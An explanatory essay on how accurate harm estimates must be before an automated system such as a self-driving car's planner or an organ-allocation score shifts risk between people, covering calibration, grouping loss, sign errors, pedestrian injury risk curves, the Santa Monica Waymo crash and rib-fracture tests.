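# Are estimates of harm good enough for an AI to shift risk from one person to another?

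## What a harm estimate must get right before risk is moved

Some automated systems can lower one person's risk of injury or death by raising another's. A self-driving car that steers away from a pedestrian may steer towards a cyclist, and a score that moves one patient up the waiting list for an organ moves another down. These systems rely on harm estimates, which are predicted probabilities that a person will suffer a stated injury or outcome, sometimes multiplied by the severity of that outcome. The same event can hurt some people much more than others, so an estimate that is right for the average adult can be badly wrong for the adult in front of the car. How accurate an estimate must be to justify moving risk is partly a moral question and partly a matter of arithmetic.

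A system shifts risk when it chooses an action that lowers one person's probability of harm and raises another's, compared with the default, which is what would happen if the system did not intervene to shift risk. Suppose a pedestrian, A, steps in front of an automated car. The default is to brake in lane. The car could also swerve while braking, which would probably spare A but endanger B, a cyclist riding alongside. Or suppose two hospital patients need a liver and only one is available. B is first in the existing queue, which is the default. Allocating the liver by a score that predicts who will die soonest without a transplant (the United Kingdom already allocates livers by score) may give it to A instead, which would lower A's probability of dying and raise B's.

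Automated cars can shift risk between people in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 scenarios of merging, turning and highway driving. They compared a planner (the software that picks the car's path) that minimised risk to the car alone with one that minimised risk to all road users together. With the second planner, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not react, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the planner shifted risk through ordinary choices, such as whether to wait at a junction or which gap to merge into.

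### Ranking people and giving them the right number

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who will be harmed above those who will not, regardless of the probabilities it gives them. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who suffers the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, the event happens in about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability.

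A score can rank patients well by risk and still be wrong about how large their risks are. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a check of two British heart-disease scores on 2 million patients. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

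Ranking people correctly by risk is sometimes enough to decide whether to shift risk from one to another. It is enough if both people's scores come from the same equation, the outcome would be equally bad for both, and the person at higher risk would also gain more from help. It is not enough when the scores come from different scales, as when a planner compares a pedestrian's head injury with a car occupant's chest injury. Even if each injury curve ranks its own victims perfectly, the comparison can be wrong if one curve overestimates risk.

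In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

- **Mean calibration** requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. A model that gives every patient the overall rate passes.
- **Weak calibration** requires that the predictions be neither too high or low overall nor too spread out or bunched. Analysts fit the outcomes to the model's log-odds $L$ with the equation $\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=a+bL$ and look for $a=0$ and $b=1$. A slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low.
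- **Moderate calibration** is the ordinary sense of the word: among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four has the event.
- **Strong calibration** requires the match to hold for every combination of predictor values, so for 60-year-old women with a given blood pressure as well as for everybody whose score happens to be 25%.

They thought strong calibration was desirable but unattainable in practice, for four reasons. The equation would need the correct form, and there may be no correct form. Coefficients fitted on finite data tend to produce predictions that are too extreme. The equation would also have to capture every curve and every interaction between predictors correctly, which is hopeless once some predictors are continuous. And predictors contain measurement error, which varies between hospitals. Their simulations supported this even under favorable conditions. With four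 predictors of three values each (81 combinations) and an equation of exactly the right form, a model fitted on 10,000 patients still missed the observed rates for individual combinations when they checked it on another 10,000. The fit was nearly perfect at 10 million.

In place of strong calibration, they offer a proof about moderate calibration. Suppose doctors treat everyone above a risk threshold that reflects how they weigh a needless treatment against a missed case. Then using a moderately calibrated model does at least as well, in total, as treating everyone or treating no one. This guarantee covers totals over a population and doesn't settle whether a good total is enough to justify a choice against a particular person.

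### Calibrated, and wrong about everyone

Suppose everyone in a large group has a score of 20%, but half truly face a 2% risk of harm and half face 38%. One in five comes to harm, so the score is calibrated, but it is off by 18 percentage points for every member.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that a person belongs to any number of groups and has a different risk in each, which philosophers call the reference class problem. They conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. The example works without them, because it needs only some fact that the model leaves out, such as bone density, that separates the 2% people from the 38% people. Even strong calibration would not help, because it covers only the predictors in the model.

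Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the hidden spread the grouping loss: the variance of the true probabilities among people with the same score. In the example it is 0.18², or 0.0324. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for harm, 0 for none), and it splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

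For the split group this comes to 0 + 0.0324 + 0.1276 = 0.16. For a group in which everyone actually faces 20%, it comes to 0 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. The calibration curves are also identical, so we cannot tell from the scores and outcomes alone whether a forecaster is right about every person or about none of them.

To find the spread, someone has to split the group by other features and count again. Perez-Lebel and colleagues did this for 15 image classifiers. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those used to train the classifiers. They found a good deal of it in most of the models on paintings, toys and tattoos of the same objects, and recalibrating the scores did not remove it. So the hidden error was largest under distribution shift, where the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

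The natural remedy is group calibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each named group, such as an age band or a sex, as well as overall. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended the idea to a very large collection of overlapping subgroups and called it multicalibration. A multicalibrated model has to separate the people at 2% risk from those at 38% if bone density is on file, but not otherwise. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) makes the related point that the method can overlook groups nobody specified.

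No one can carry the subdivision down to single people, either. Each person is either hurt or not, once, so data can reveal average outcomes over large enough groups but never an individual probability, which is the starting point of *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Zhao and colleagues proved a formal version of this limit in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020). If a forecaster always gives the same answer to the same case, no test on a finite dataset can establish that it is calibrated for individuals. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check. A model that fails it is certainly doing something wrong, but passing does little to show that the model's estimates are right.

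### The rule depends on a difference

The simplest rule for moving risk is to shift only if the expected harm removed from A exceeds the expected harm added to B. Write $h_A$ for the harm removed and $h_B$ for the harm added. The system should shift only if

$$D = h_A - h_B > 0.$$

Each term is a change in probability multiplied by a severity, so the rule uses four probabilities: the probability of harm to A and to B under the default course, and the same two under the alternative. Someone who thinks that B's claim not to be put in danger outweighs A's claim to be rescued will want $D$ to exceed zero by some margin. Adding a margin changes how much evidence is needed but not the form of the rule.

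The rule depends on the estimates getting the sign of $D$ right. A sign error is a mistake about which of two options does less harm, as opposed to how much harm each does. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) illustrates the difference with two models that estimate a treatment's effect on a person it would help. One model greatly overestimates the benefit, which leads to a decision to treat. The other model's estimate is much closer to the true figure but falls just below zero, which leads to a decision not to treat, so the less accurate model produces the better choice. The paper's examples come from marketing, where a wrong choice wastes a discount, but the same logic applies when a wrong choice leaves someone with a broken leg.

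The rule depends on $D$, the difference between the two estimates, so an error of the same size and direction in both cancels. If both are 5 points too high, $D$ does not change. If both are double the truth, $D$ is doubled too. Its sign stays the same, but a shift might then clear a margin it should have missed. An error in B's estimate alone changes $D$ by the full amount of the error.

Jolini and Hazelrigg (2021), in *Differential Utility*, give an example from aviation. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, airlines wanted to fly closer together over the North Atlantic. No two commercial aircraft had ever collided on an ocean route, so the decision had to rest on a mathematical model, which treated aircraft as boxes and assumed pilots never saw one another. Its estimate of the collision risk was probably not accurate even to within a factor of ten. But the model made the same crude assumptions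 for every proposed layout of tracks, and Jolini and Hazelrigg argue that it could therefore support a confident statement that one layout was safer than another. Nobody could check that ranking against actual collisions, so the case for it rests on the reasoning about shared assumptions. That reasoning seems sound for two layouts over the same ocean, but less so for two people of different ages on different vehicles, who have much less in common.

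The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the shift would remove a 30% risk from A and put a 20% risk on B, with equally severe injuries, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The best guess for $D$ is 10 points in favour of shifting. Its standard error depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two errors:

$$\sigma_D = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

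If the errors are independent, $\sigma_D$ is 14.1 points. The best guess is then only 0.71 standard errors above zero, and if the errors are normally distributed, the chance that $D$ is negative is about 24%. If the errors are correlated at 0.9, $\sigma_D$ falls to 4.5 points and that chance drops to about 1%, even though the individual estimates are no more accurate.

These figures assume a flat prior, which treats every true difference as equally likely before the estimates are seen. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) shows that under this assumption the chance of the wrong sign equals the one-sided p-value. The chance is higher if true differences between two such people are usually small. If they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the same estimates give a 34% chance of a sign error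 with independent errors and 2% with correlated ones. Statisticians call this a Type S error, a term from Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000). Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) urges researchers to calculate the probability of such an error when designing a study, above all a small and noisy one. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) uses the complement, the probability that an estimate and the truth share a sign. This probability is near one half when the estimated difference is close to zero and approaches one as the difference grows relative to its error.

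A standard error of 10 points is realistic for at least some clinical models. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the output of CRASH, a score for patients with head injuries, for a hypothetical 54-year-old: a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. That implies a standard error of about 5.5 points, but the interval covers only the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the original sample. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant, also varying the type of model, the handling of measurements and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 points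 on average, compared with 4 points when only the sample changed. A span of 39 points corresponds to a standard error of roughly 10, even though the models were very good at distinguishing malignant tumours from benign ones, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.93. More than a third of the tumours were malignant, and the spans would be narrower for rarer outcomes.

The correlation between the error for A and the error for B is harder to find, because calibration curves and AUCs describe one score in one population and don't measure it.

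### Where the errors come from

Three separate things can be wrong with a harm estimate, and they differ in how likely they are to cancel.

The system can be wrong about its situation. A car may misjudge its own speed or mistake a child for an adult, and a hospital computer may rely on last week's blood test. Misjudging the car's speed affects the estimates for both A and B, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but mistaking a child for an adult affects only one estimate, and that error stays in the difference.

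The system can be right about the situation and wrong about how the average person fares in it. For road crashes, the estimate of average harm usually comes from an injury risk curve, a fitted formula that converts a physical measure such as impact speed into a probability of injury. In medicine, it comes from the equation behind the risk score. The sample used to fit the curve or equation may have been too small, its form may be wrong, or it may have been fitted to a different population. A and B largely share these errors if both estimates come from the same curve, but the errors are mostly separate if A is on foot and B is in a car. Larger samples only partly help. In the ovarian study, they reduced the variation due to sampling but barely changed the variation due to modelling choices and differences between hospitals.

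Last, a particular person may differ from the average, and there is no reason to expect A and B to share this error. The shape of the error's distribution matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, half of the people with a score of 20% face a 2% risk and half face 38%. If the system moves a 30% risk from A to one of them, the average reduction is 10 points, as the scores imply, but half of the moves are sign errors that each raise the risk by a net 8 points. Suppose instead that 19 in 20 of them face 16% and the twentieth, who is very frail, faces 96%. The average is still 20%, the spread is about the same, and the average reduction is again 10 points. Only one move in 20 is now a sign error, but it gives B a 96% risk to spare A a 30% risk.

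## Pedestrian injury curves and what they say about one person

A planner choosing between two pedestrians needs an estimate of how likely each is to be seriously harmed if the car hits them. That estimate usually comes from an injury risk curve based on impact speed. Researchers have fitted such curves to crash records for decades, mainly to help governments set speed limits. Most look for the speed at which a pedestrian has a 10% risk of a fatal or MAIS 3+ injury, according to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British report. MAIS 3+ means that the person's worst injury is rated serious or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). The average risk over everybody who might step into the road is the right number for setting a speed limit, but it is a much weaker guide when a car has to choose between two people.

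### From crash records to a curve

To draw a curve, researchers gather records of crashes in which a car hit a pedestrian, and note the speed at impact and whether the pedestrian died. They then fit the logistic equation

$$P(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bv)}}$$

where $v$ is the speed in km/h and $P$ is the probability of death. The number $b$ sets how steeply the risk climbs: each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death, $P/(1-P)$, by $e^b$. Changing $a$ slides the whole curve left or right. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, give the values for 490 German crashes from 1999 to 2007, of which 36 were fatal: $a=-6.9$ and $b=0.090$. With these values the risk of death is about 8% at 50 km/h and reaches 50% at 77 km/h, and each extra km/h raises the odds of death by 9%.

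In about 85% of the German pedestrian cases, investigators estimate the impact speed from the braking distance and an estimate of how hard the car braked. The speed is the square root of twice the deceleration times the distance, so a 10% error in the distance changes the speed by only about 5%. Rosén and Sander put the typical error at around 15% of the true speed, or 7.5 km/h at 50 km/h. Random errors of this kind flatten the curve, which makes speed look a little less important than it is, though they found the curve fairly insensitive to them. A systematic error would matter more, because it would shift the whole curve to higher or lower speeds. To check for one, they compared the median speed in fatal crashes across three countries. It was 57 km/h in the German data and between 50 and 60 km/h in older Australian and British data, so any systematic error is probably small, unless all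 three sets of investigators made the same one.

### Why the older curves were too high

Police and hospitals almost always record a death, but they may never hear of a pedestrian who walked away with a bruise, so deaths make up too large a share of recorded crashes. *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* (Rosén, Stigson and Sander, 2011) found that every paper written before 2000 had used data with a large bias of this kind and had therefore overestimated the risk. At 50 km/h, the older estimates of the risk of death ranged from 40% to 90%, while the corrected estimates are roughly 10%.

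The algebra of the bias is simple. Suppose a fatal crash is $k$ times as likely as a survivable one to get into the file. At every speed, the odds of death in the file are then $k$ times the real odds:

$$\log(\text{odds in the file}) = (a+\log k) + bv$$

The slope $b$ does not change, but the curve shifts left by $(\log k)/b$ km/h, so every speed looks more dangerous than it is.

The usual remedy is to weight each case in proportion to the number of similar crashes nationwide. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, did this for 422 American pedestrians aged 15 and over who were hit by cars and light trucks between 1994 and 1998. Of these, 15.6% died, compared with 8.3% of all such pedestrians in the country. After weighting, each pedestrian who died represented about 108 people, and each with light injuries or none represented about 265. Weighting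 raised the speed at which the estimated risk of death reached 10% from 19 mph to 23 mph.

Biased sampling, rather than later improvements in cars and hospitals, seems to explain most of the gap between the older and modern curves. Tefft also reports a reanalysis by Davis (2001) of British crashes from 1966 to 1979, weighted to match national statistics. In that reanalysis, the risk of death reaches 10% only at 33 mph (53 km/h), which is about the same speed as on the modern German curve.

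Weighting can correct only for crashes that appear in the national figures, and those figures miss light injuries too, so even a weighted curve may somewhat overstate the risk of death. When Tefft assumed that the true number of pedestrians with light injuries or none was 50% higher than the official one, and the number with incapacitating injuries 10% higher, the speed for a 10% risk of death rose from 23 to 26 mph.

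Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, are less convinced that weighting is needed. They pooled 20 studies, only five of which had used weights, and found that each extra km/h multiplied the odds of death by 1.107. The figure for the weighted studies alone was similar, at 1.094. But oversampling deaths changes $a$ and not the slope $b$, so we should expect similar slopes even if the unweighted curves are much too high. Their stronger objection is that national statistics do not record impact speeds, so nobody can check whether the deaths in a sample have the right spread of speeds, and weights based on severity alone cannot correct the spread if it is wrong.

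### How far the curves disagree

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, by Monfort and Mueller (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides the most recent American curve. The table compares it with the others by the impact speeds at which a pedestrian's risk of death reaches 10% and 50%. Tefft's figures are from the 2013 journal version, which slightly revised the earlier report.

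| Curve | Crashes | 10% risk of death | 50% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosén and Sander | Germany, 1999–2007 | 52 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Tefft | United States, 1994–1998 | 39 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Hussain and colleagues | 15 studies from six countries | 37 km/h | 59 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | United States, 2015–2022 | 50 km/h | 68 km/h |

*Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022), a later German analysis, adds crashes up to 2020. Monfort and Mueller describe its results as broadly consistent with the earlier German work and put the speed for a 10% risk of death in the German data at 56 km/h.

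At 50 km/h, Hussain and colleagues put the risk of death at 29%, while Monfort and Mueller put it at about 10%. The pooled curve from Hussain and colleagues is probably too high, since most of the studies behind it did not correct for oversampling. The German and American curves differ partly because the vehicles differ. When Monfort and Mueller recalculated their curve for a passenger car of typical height, it came close to the German one, which is based mostly on passenger cars. They were less able to explain why their fatality curve resembles Tefft's at high speeds, even though American vehicles have grown taller since the 1990s. One possible reason they give is that Tefft's sample had more pickup trucks (13% versus 8%) and some cargo vans.

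The curves differ much less in slope than in level. Each extra km/h raises the odds of death by about 9% in Rosén and Sander's curve, 10% in Tefft's 2011 report, 11% in the pooled studies and 13% in Monfort and Mueller's curve. This is reassuring for a choice between two pedestrians, because an error in the level of a single curve does not change which of them is at higher risk.

That protection weakens when the two people are different kinds of road user. Lübbe and colleagues fitted separate curves for four groups in collisions with the front of a car. The risk of serious injury reached 10% at a closing speed of 29 km/h for pedestrians, 44 for cyclists, 48 for motorcyclists and 112 for car drivers. A planner comparing a pedestrian with a driver therefore has to rely on the absolute risk given by both curves.

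### The formula in Monfort and Mueller

Monfort and Mueller used 202 crashes in which the front of a moving vehicle hit a pedestrian, most of them in Michigan and the rest in California, New Jersey and Texas. The pedestrians, 119 male and 83 female, were aged 16 to 92, and the average impact speed was 43 km/h. Because the Michigan database focuses on severe crashes by design, they weighted the cases to match national figures for how badly pedestrians are hurt. They used a standard conversion to turn police injury grades, which are cruder than doctors' grades, into MAIS scores.

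Their formula for a fatal or MAIS 3+ injury takes the speed $s$ in km/h, the height $h$ of the bonnet's leading edge in cm, the pedestrian's sex $m$ (1 for male, 0 for female) and age $y$ in years. Each enters as a distance from the sample average:

$$\begin{aligned}\log\frac{P}{1-P} = {}&-0.460 + 0.091(s-42.79) + 0.039(h-85.25)\\ &- 0.119(m-0.59) + 0.029(y-42.42)\\ &+ 0.002(s-42.79)(h-85.25)\end{aligned}$$

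Overall, the risk of such an injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

A higher bonnet makes serious injury more likely, especially at higher speeds. The median pickup's bonnet in the sample was 33 cm higher than the median car's. A high front hits the pedestrian in the torso and tends to throw them forward, where the vehicle may run over them, instead of rolling them up onto the bonnet. At 24 km/h, the pedestrian's risk of serious injury was 9.4% with the car and 10.8% with the pickup. The risks rose to 29% and 60% at the average speed, and to 51.8% and 90.5% at 56 km/h. The last term of the formula captures this interaction between height and speed, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

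The sample is small for estimating how risk differs between pedestrians. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of serious injury by 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies) of 1.07 to 1.13. Each year of age multiplies the odds by 1.03, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.06. Men's odds are 0.89 times women's, but the interval runs from 0.34 to 2.28, so they might be about a third of women's odds or more than twice as high. The evidence on deaths is weaker still, with an interval for sex of 0.30 to 6.42 and no statistically significant effect of age.

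### Two pedestrians

Suppose a car with a bonnet of average height is heading for a 30-year-old woman and will hit her at 40 km/h even with full braking. It could instead steer into an 80-year-old woman, whom it would hit at 35 km/h. If the planner doesn't know the women's ages, or isn't allowed to use them, it can set both to the sample average of 42. The formula then gives a 34% risk of serious or fatal injury for the first woman and 25% for the second, so steering looks like the better choice. With their true ages, the risks are 27% and 50%, so steering nearly doubles the risk.

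This is a sign error, and the planner could make it with a perfectly accurate measurement of its own speed and a curve that is right on average. It is easy to see where the error comes from. When we subtract one woman's log-odds from the other's, everything they share drops out, including the constant that oversampling distorts. What remains is fifty years of age against 5 km/h of speed:

$$50\times0.029 - 5\times0.091 = 1.45 - 0.455 \approx 1.0$$

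In this formula fifty years count for as much as 16 km/h, and steering saves only 5.

The interval for age matters here because the effect compounds over fifty years. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.01 per year, they grow about 1.6-fold over that span, compared with about 18-fold if the yearly factor is 1.06. The table shows how this changes the two women's risks, with the rest of the formula held fixed. In the last column, the car instead slows to 25 km/h before it reaches the older woman.

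| Age effect | 30-year-old at 40 km/h | 80-year-old at 35 km/h | 80-year-old at 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 27% | 50% | 29% |
| Low end (1.01 a year) | 32% | 33% | 16% |
| High end (1.06 a year) | 20% | 75% | 55% |

In the original example, steering is riskier throughout the interval, although the two risks are almost equal at the low end. If we also account for uncertainty about speed, and assume independent, normally distributed errors and a flat prior, there is about a 5% chance that steering would be safer. The estimates are therefore fairly reliable for identifying which choice does less harm, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, since steering could add anywhere from 1 to 55 percentage points of risk.

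If the car can slow to 25 km/h, the formula no longer shows whether steering would reduce the risk. The best estimate is that steering makes little difference, but the interval runs from halving the risk to nearly tripling it.

Tefft's data, from different crashes two decades earlier, also support the conclusion against steering at 35 km/h. Tefft estimated that a 70-year-old faces about the same risk of severe injury as a 30-year-old hit at a speed 15 km/h (9.3 mph) higher, with an interval of 8.5 to 21.6 km/h (5.3 to 13.4 mph). Even the low end exceeds the 5 km/h that steering would save. The comparison is rough, because Tefft counted only deaths and injuries of grade 4 and above.

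Neither study is much use for estimating the risk to this particular 80-year-old. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, only a quarter of the pedestrians were older than about 57, so the figure for an 80-year-old depends heavily on the assumption that the log-odds rise in a straight line with age. The formula also gives every 80-year-old woman the same risk at the same speed, but laboratory tests on ribs show large differences between people of similar age. A real planner would also have to estimate her age from camera images, and rules on automated driving may forbid it to use age at all.

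### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car, a Jaguar I-Pace, was empty after just dropping off a passenger. It had turned left at a stop sign and was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

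The car braked in its lane and shifted no risk to anyone else, but the crash is still a useful test of harm estimates because Waymo used one to defend the outcome. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the company said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

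For an adult, a difference of that size matters. For a woman of average age and a bonnet of average height, the formula from Monfort and Mueller gives a risk of serious or fatal injury of about 10% at 14 mph and 3% at 6 mph. They left out everyone under 16 because a child's height changes where a bonnet strikes the body. Tefft also left out children under 15, since only five of the 126 in the database had died. Entering an age of nine in Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about 4% at 14 mph, which is lower than for any adult woman. That figure is worthless because it extends a line fitted to adults and ignores the effect of a child's height on where the bonnet strikes.

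The 14 mph comes from a model of a human driver that Waymo calls NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the conflict". The driver is alert and already looking in the right direction. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, explains in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers only what happens after the child comes into view. This driver takes longer than the computer to react, so braking starts later and the car is going faster when it hits her.

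Koopman objects that a careful driver would have been going more slowly before that. A child stepping out from between vehicles is ordinary outside a school at drop-off time, and a competent driver allows for it. The federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is also examining whether the car used appropriate caution. The document opening its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

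Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed matters. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. In slowing from 17 to 14 mph, the imagined driver takes 93 off the square of the speed (289 − 196). If the same driver had approached at 11.4 mph instead of 17 and braked over the same distance, the impact speed would have been about 6 mph, the same as the Waymo's, despite the driver's slower reactions. In practice it would have been lower, because a slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts, leaving more room to brake. This assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car in both cases.

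Plenty of real drivers would have done worse. Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. So the car may have done better than a typical driver and worse than a careful one. Waymo's comparison with an alert driver approaching at the same speed cannot show whether either is true.

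It is also uncertain whether the car kept to the speed limit throughout. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet earlier. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, the local site Santa Monica Next inferred that the Waymo had probably been going over 15 mph in the school zone moments before the crash. But the car might have been speeding up after its turn, and the NTSB gives no speed for that stretch. The board released its account in March 2026 and had not published a probable cause by September.

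## Differences between bodies in rib fracture tests

Curves fitted to road crashes can't separate differences between people from differences between crashes, because no two recorded crashes are the same. A laboratory can repeat the same crash with a different body each time. Most of this work concerns the ribs of car occupants, since broken ribs are among the most common severe injuries in cars and make death more likely, especially for older people.

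### Donated bodies, dummies and computer models

Direct evidence of how much load a human chest can take comes from tests on donated bodies, called post-mortem human subjects (PMHS). Experimenters belt a body into a seat on a sled, change the sled's speed as suddenly as a crash would, and count the broken ribs at autopsy. Laboratories have run hundreds of these tests over the past 50 years. In *Reassessing PMHS Rib Fractures in Front Sled Tests to Improve Modern Restraint Systems*, Brumbelow (2024) found 113 that resembled a frontal crash in a modern car.

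Dead bodies are imperfect substitutes for living people in crash tests. In *Identifying Thoracic Injury Factors* (2024), Brumbelow found that living drivers break ribs lower in the chest than dead bodies do, and more ribs on the side nearest the middle of the car. One reason may be that a dead body cannot brace against the steering wheel. Autopsies also pick up many fractures that X-rays miss. In one comparison that Brumbelow cites, radiologists spotted 24% of the fractures in bodies tested with a belt and airbag, and 44% in those tested with a belt alone. At those rates, three broken ribs on an X-ray could mean 6 to 12 at autopsy.

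Carmakers need a test they can repeat, so they use crash-test dummies. A dummy has a few metal ribs and sensors that record forces, accelerations and how far the chest is pushed in. An injury risk curve converts these readings into a probability of injury. According to Larsson's *Human Body Model Morphing for Assessment of Crash Rib Fracture Risk* (2023), the adult dummy sizes come from measurements of Americans in the 1970s. By 2008, about two-thirds of American men weighed more than the "average" male dummy. The chest readings also predict real injuries poorly. For THOR, one of the two main dummies for frontal crashes, Brumbelow cites a comparison in which greater chest compression was associated with fewer injuries in real crashes.

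Computer models of the body avoid some of these problems. They divide the body into many small elements and calculate how each one deforms in a crash, which gives the strain in every rib. Strain is how much the bone stretches, as a percentage of its original length. Much of the recent evidence comes from the SAFER model, developed in Sweden.

### From strain to a probability of fracture

To turn strain into risk, Larsson, Blennow and colleagues (2021), in *Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age*, used tests in which another laboratory had pulled strips of rib bone from 58 people, aged 17 to 99, until they snapped. The probability that a rib breaks at strain $\varepsilon$ in a person aged $y$ is

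$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\varepsilon+2.9866+0.0130\,y}{0.3026}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a strain of 2%, the risk is about 2% at age 25, 13% at 45 and 56% at 75. The strain that a rib can bear falls by about 12% with each decade of age. Sex made no significant difference.

Among people of the same age, breaking strain on a log scale has a standard deviation of 0.3026, which equals the effect of about 23 years of ageing (0.3026 divided by 0.0130). So a 45-year-old whose bone is one standard deviation weaker than usual for their age breaks a rib at the strain typical of a 68-year-old. Some of that spread may come from the strip of bone tested rather than the person, since each person contributed only one strip.

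The SAFER model applies the formula to the peak strain in each of the 24 ribs, then combines the results into a probability that at least two break, treating each rib's fracture as independent of the others.

### The same load on different bodies

*Influences of human thorax variability on population rib fracture risk prediction* (Larsson, Iraeus and colleagues, 2023) collects three sets of tests. Within each set, all the bodies took nearly the same load. In the first, experimenters compressed the chests of eight bodies by 28%, give or take one percentage point. Two of the bodies had no fractures and one had 17. In the second, five reclined and belted bodies went through a frontal sled test and had between 0 and 22 fractures each. In the third, a side impact at 3 m/s, three of seven bodies had no fractures and one had six.

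Samples this small can't show the shape of the distribution in the whole population. Some of the spread was also predictable, since the experimenters who compressed the eight chests found that tolerance depends on age. But chance alone can't explain such extremes. If each of a body's 24 ribs had the same independent 10% chance of breaking, about one body in 12 would have no fractures and almost none would have close to 17. A higher chance per rib would make 17 fractures more likely, but then hardly any bodies would have none. More plausibly, if one of a person's ribs is weak, the others tend to be weak too, so an estimate based on average bone is wrong for all of them.

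### Which differences matter most

To find out what makes one chest weaker than another, Larsson and colleagues varied 15 properties of the SAFER model, which represents a man of average height and weight. Six described the shape of the ribcage. Three were the width and height of the ribs in cross-section and the thickness of their hard outer bone. The other six were the mechanical properties of that outer bone, the spongy bone inside it, the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone, fat, chest muscle, and the muscle between the ribs.

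They varied most of these properties over a range covering about 95% of the available measurements, and kept age at 45 throughout. They simulated two crashes, a frontal crash with a 45 km/h change of speed and a side impact with a 24 km/h change that pushed the door in by 88 mm. They chose these speeds so that the unaltered model had about an even chance of breaking two or more ribs.

The same three properties affected risk most in both crashes. Holding the thickness of the outer bone constant would remove about 40% of the variance in risk, compared with 30% for the material of that bone and 20% to 25% for the width of the ribs. These shares overlap because the effect of thin bone depends on how stiff and wide the rib is. The shape of the ribcage had little effect for most people, and fat and muscle had almost none.

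The percentages are only rough estimates. Each simulation took about six hours, so the team estimated the variance by changing one property at a time instead of simulating thousands of random bodies. Differences between bodies can also matter most when the average risk is near 50%, because nobody breaks a rib in a very gentle crash and nearly everybody does in a violent enough one.

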